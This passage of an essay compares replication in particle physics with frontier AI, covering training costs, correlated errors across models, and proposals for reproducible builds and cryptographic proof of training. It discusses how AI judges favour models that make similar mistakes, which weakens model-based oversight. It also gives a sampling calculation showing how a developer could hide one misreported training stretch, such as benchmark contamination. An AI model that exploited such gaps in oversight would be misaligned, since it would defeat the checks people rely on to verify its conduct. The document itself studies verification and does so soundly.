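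OPERA shows both the value and the limits of a collaboration checking its own work. Its members found both faults before ICARUS published, and Cartwright knows of nobody outside who had identified the exact cause in advance. But they had missed the faults in the repeated tests that, according to Nautilus, Ereditato drove the team through from the spring of 2011 until the announcement on 23 September. The analysis was blind, with one team fitting the arrival times against an uncalibrated reference and another applying the calibration. This kept the analysts' hopes from biasing the result, but the second team applied a fibre delay that was no longer correct. The collaboration voted by a large majority to announce, and Ereditato now says that the few who voted against were right.

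Giacomelli explains that the team had to wait for the 2011 run to end before remeasuring the fibre, which it did on 6–8 December. If the collaboration had waited eleven weeks to release the result, internal review might have caught the error in private. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that the physicist Matthew Strassler asked why the checks had not come first. Ereditato replied that it was right to release an uncomfortable result for scrutiny and then look for an explanation. News of the result had already leaked, which made waiting harder. Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned after a vote of no confidence that fell short of the two-thirds needed to remove them. Other teams with a strange result may take their resignations as a reason to keep it private.

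In other cases, review failed without any such bad luck. Nobody at Berkeley traced the chains to the raw data before publication. DeepMind's researchers noticed that one of their three estimates disagreed with the other two, but they found a plausible explanation and the mistake went uncorrected for two years. CDF spent ten years analyzing its W mass measurement, and the result still conflicts with nearly every other measurement.

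Insiders are better at locating a fault because they have the apparatus and the records, while outsiders are better at showing that a fault exists. The good record of the LHC collaborations doesn't show that insiders could do both jobs alone, because ATLAS physicists review their work knowing that CMS can soon test it.

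## Whether frontier AI could have independent second builds

Frontier AI has no pair of teams like ATLAS and CMS, which share one machine and test the same claims. Several companies can afford to train a frontier model, but they keep most of their methods to themselves.

### Which layers two teams could share

A frontier model depends on a computing cluster, training data and a training recipe, meaning the code and settings. These three layers, the trained model and the tests people run on it each have a rough counterpart at the LHC.

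| Layer | Counterpart at the LHC | If two teams share it | If each team has its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | Beams | Nobody has to build a second cluster, but a fault in the chips or basic software could affect both models | A hardware or software fault affects one model |
| Training data | Collisions | Both models learn the same gaps, errors and leaked test questions | The overlap is still large, because most text comes from the public web |
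| Training recipe | Detector design and calibration | The second team saves most of the research and copies the mistakes | A mistaken design choice can come to light |
| Trained model | Recorded data | Both teams can study one model closely | The teams learn how much the result depends on chance |
| Evaluation | Analysis | Scores are comparable, with the same blind spots | Errors in one team's tests can come to light at low cost |

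The cluster differs most from its counterpart at the LHC, the accelerator, whose one pair of beams supplies both detectors at once. Two training runs cannot use the same processors at the same time, so a second run needs as much computing as the first, even on a shared cluster.

Sharing the recipe would save far more. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on research and development, and a team with a finished recipe could skip most of the experiments. But a team that copied GPT-3's recipe in 2020 would also have copied its mistake of training on far too little text.

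The ATLAS and CMS detectors can both measure the Higgs boson because the particle does not depend on who built the detector. If two companies' models behave differently, however, each company may be right about its own. A second build can test a claim about causes, such as the effect of a training method, but outsiders need access to the original model to check a claim about that model alone.

### What a frontier model costs beside a detector

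Bengio and colleagues put the computing for a current frontier training run at about $500 million. The materials for CMS cost 550 million Swiss francs (CMS Collaboration, 2013), or about $480 million at the exchange rate in CERN's *Cost comparisons*. Neither figure includes staff. For models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost, hardware for 47–67% and energy for the rest.

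Many funders shared the cost of the detectors. CERN paid 14% of the materials budget for ATLAS and 20% for CMS, according to Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost*. The collaborations paid the rest, and CMS alone has members from 182 institutes in 42 countries. The American part of ATLAS's construction cost $164 million, according to US ATLAS. The materials for CMS cost about 12% as much as the LHC itself, which cost 4.6 billion francs.

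A second AI model would not be such a small addition, and its price is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 shows that the cost grows about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 Epoch AI reports. At 3.5, a $500 million run would cost $1.75 billion after one year and $6.1 billion after two, more than the LHC cost.

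Physicists can use a detector for decades, but somebody would have to pay for a second model in every generation. If this trend continued, second builds in three successive years would cost about $8.4 billion in computing. But the trend may not last. Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation to cost from $1 billion to $10 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, suggests that growth in frontier computing may be slowing as power, capital and data run short.

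### Price, secrecy or speed

Price alone prevents universities from building a second frontier model. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot compete at the frontier and should instead judge the quality of research and look after the records that make it reproducible. This makes financial sense, but if every university did so, only companies could check claims about full-scale models, and they would still hold the records.

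Price is less of a barrier to rebuilding older models. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that by 2026 a few million dollars would pay for a copy of a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier, and concludes that a determined state "can always build last year's model." Secrecy is a separate barrier, and it does not shrink as chips improve. Outsiders can cheaply build something as good as GPT-3, but they cannot rebuild GPT-3 itself because OpenAI never released its training text.

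A replication is worth less if the field has moved on by the time it is finished. The final training run of BLOOM alone took BigScience three and a half months. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by only about three months, so a closed model can lose its lead to open-weight models before a second team could finish copying it. A team without a cluster would take much longer. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. At fivefold growth per year, the computing used for frontier models would increase about 29-fold in that time.

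The mass of the W boson will be the same whenever physicists measure it again. A finding about last year's AI model is still useful if its developer has kept the same training method, but it comes too late for the people who relied on that model.

The main barrier depends on who wants to build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all pay for a second build of a rival's model, but they lack the recipe. Universities lack both the recipe and the money. Governments could find the money, but they would have to start early because they would probably also need a cluster.

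### Whether rival companies already confirm one another

Several rival laboratories have already independently tested some general claims about AI. They reproduced GPT-3's main abilities, reached conclusions close to DeepMind's about how to divide computing power between model size and training data, and confirmed that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics. These companies write their own code and have no wish to make a rival look good, so their agreement is good evidence that the general methods work.

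Agreement between models from different companies is weak evidence that any one model's answers are right, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
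|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models erred at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 60% | 42% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. In a third experiment, in which 20 models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, the models' errors were also correlated.

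Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy mattered more. In the Helm data, a typical pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, and being from the same company added about 2 points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rose to about 74%. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, agreed on 99.9% of such questions, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

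Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the same thing differently. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the team subtracted the agreement to expect from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/9, or 50% of questions. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3, on a scale where independent models score 0. The real measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it reflects near misses as well as final answers.

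Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. This reduced the chance that one model in a pair had learned from the other. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and a different model design did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

The two studies are not fully independent either, because both took answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. A faulty answer key could also produce part of the pattern, since strong models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and tested models that are now old.

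Newer tests on other material support the same conclusion, though each has its own weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula for shared errors, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the typical error by only 8% if the correlation is 0.77, compared with 32% if it is 0.2, as it might be for people. Some of the models' correlation may come from events that surprised everybody, which would make any set of forecasters wrong together.

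*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of the gap comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote gives no way to identify which one.

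Shared errors also affect evaluation, because companies increasingly use AI models to grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers as correct, and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. A company that has a rival's model grade its own therefore doesn't get a fully independent check.

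### What the proposals would check

The proposals for more redundancy fall short of a CMS for AI in different ways.

| Proposal | What it would check | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | Claims about training at or near full scale | Governments |
| Public computing programmes | Claims about models of moderate size | Taxpayers, through grants of computing time |
| Replication at smaller scale | Whether a training method has the claimed effect on small models | Universities and research funders |
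| Release of intermediate checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared, and parts of a run | The developer, in secrecy lost; outsiders, for reruns |
| Reproducible-build rules | Whether the declared inputs produce the released model | Developers, for records and slower computing; a consortium, for checks |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether the developer's records of a run are genuine | The developer and whoever does the checking |

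"CERN for AI" refers to several plans for governments to jointly fund a large AI laboratory. A single public laboratory would add another builder, but it would check a company's claim about a method only if the company published the method or the laboratory happened to try it. Copying CERN more closely would mean funding two teams on one cluster, with separate data and code and an agreement to test the same claims. Their two training runs would cost about $1 billion in computing at current prices.

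Public computing programmes already exist on a smaller scale, and BLOOM and Apertus were both trained on national supercomputers. Apertus used computing worth about $12 million, roughly a fortieth of a frontier run. Computing on this scale is too little to test claims about the largest models, but it is enough to compare training methods. Training ten models the size of the largest Olmo 3, five with a method and five without it, would cost about $27.5 million at the Allen Institute's price and would also show how much the results vary by chance. However, a method may work on a model with 32 billion parameters and fail on one fifty times larger.

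Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, let outsiders find out when a behaviour appeared, as the researchers in Singapore did with DeepSeek's "aha moment". Outsiders can also restart training from a checkpoint with a single setting changed. This costs much less than a new run if the checkpoint comes from late in training, but the restarted run inherits any mistake made before the checkpoint was saved.

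A software program has a reproducible build if anybody who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, which lets users detect a tampered version. Hatta wants similar rules for AI. A developer would list every input in machine-readable form, including the exact training text, software versions, settings and hardware. Where exact repetition is impractical, the developer would state in advance how large a numerical difference to accept. Independent bodies, perhaps a consortium, would rerun all or part of the training and publish the results. Hatta would start with small models because he thinks demanding a full rebuild of a frontier model is unrealistic at 2026 prices.

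Making large models repeatable slows them down. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, got an 8-billion-parameter model to give identical answers in 1,000 runs, but the runs took about 61.5% longer. Another team cut the slowdown to about 34%. Both figures are for answering questions, not for training. If training a frontier model slowed by a similar amount, the delay would add at least $170 million to the cost of a $500 million run.

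Cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show that its records are genuine without publishing them. It relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. One version would work like this:

1. During training, the developer computes hashes of the data, the code and every checkpoint, and gives them to a verifier.
2. After training, the verifier chooses some stretches of the run at random.
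3. The developer hands over the data, code and checkpoints for those stretches, perhaps in a secure room. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The verifier repeats the chosen stretches and compares the results with the next checkpoints.

Suppose a $500 million run has 100 stretches and the verifier repeats ten, at a cost of about $50 million. If the developer had misreported 20 stretches, the verifier would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one. If the developer had misreported only one, for example to hide that the training data contained the answers to a benchmark, the chance would be 10%.

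Exact rebuilding and proof of training are both forms of reproduction. They would catch a false description, such as Berkeley's investigators found in their own files, but a mistake in the recipe itself would recur every time, as OPERA's timing error did. Finding that mistake takes a team that trains a model differently.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that second builds could spread dangerous capabilities. Every additional copy of a frontier model is one more for thieves to steal, and a published recipe helps anybody who can pay for the computing. But a verifier or a second team could check the work privately, under the kind of access that companies have begun to give embedded evaluators, and publish only its conclusions. If a determined state can build last year's model anyway, keeping a recipe secret only delays others, though a delay is valuable when it gives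 people time to repair the software that a new model could attack. The objection therefore seems strong against releasing the newest models and their full recipes, and weak against small-scale replication or proof of training.

Companies would also lose money by revealing methods that their rivals lack. Delayed release would reduce the loss. The LHC collaborations wait five years before releasing data, which would be far too long for AI, where a recipe might lose much of its commercial value within a year or two. A rule that bound every large developer would also ensure that the first to publish was not the only one to reveal its methods, although companies outside the rule could benefit without revealing theirs.

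Hatta considers the objection that reproducibility rules would entrench the largest firms, which can most easily afford the extra staff and computing. He replies that the rules should depend on a model's size and use, come into force gradually and rely on shared checking services, so that the burden is comparable for everyone. This would protect a university group that trains small models, but it would do less for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the full rules before it had the revenue to pay for compliance.

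The last objection is that a second build wastes money on a model that adds nothing new. This was easy to answer at the LHC, because CMS cost a small fraction of what the machine did and makes discoveries of its own. A second frontier model needs as much computing as the first. It could still be useful, as Boltz-1 was to drug companies that could not use AlphaFold 3, but that may not justify $500 million.

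However, the companies already pay for much of this duplication. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train large models for similar purposes, using money from customers and investors, who don't get the benefit of an independent check. If one company published a training method that it claimed made models more honest, the others could test it in experiments they already planned to run and report whether it worked. This would cost far less than a new laboratory, but the others would have to publish failures as well as successes, which companies have little commercial reason to do.
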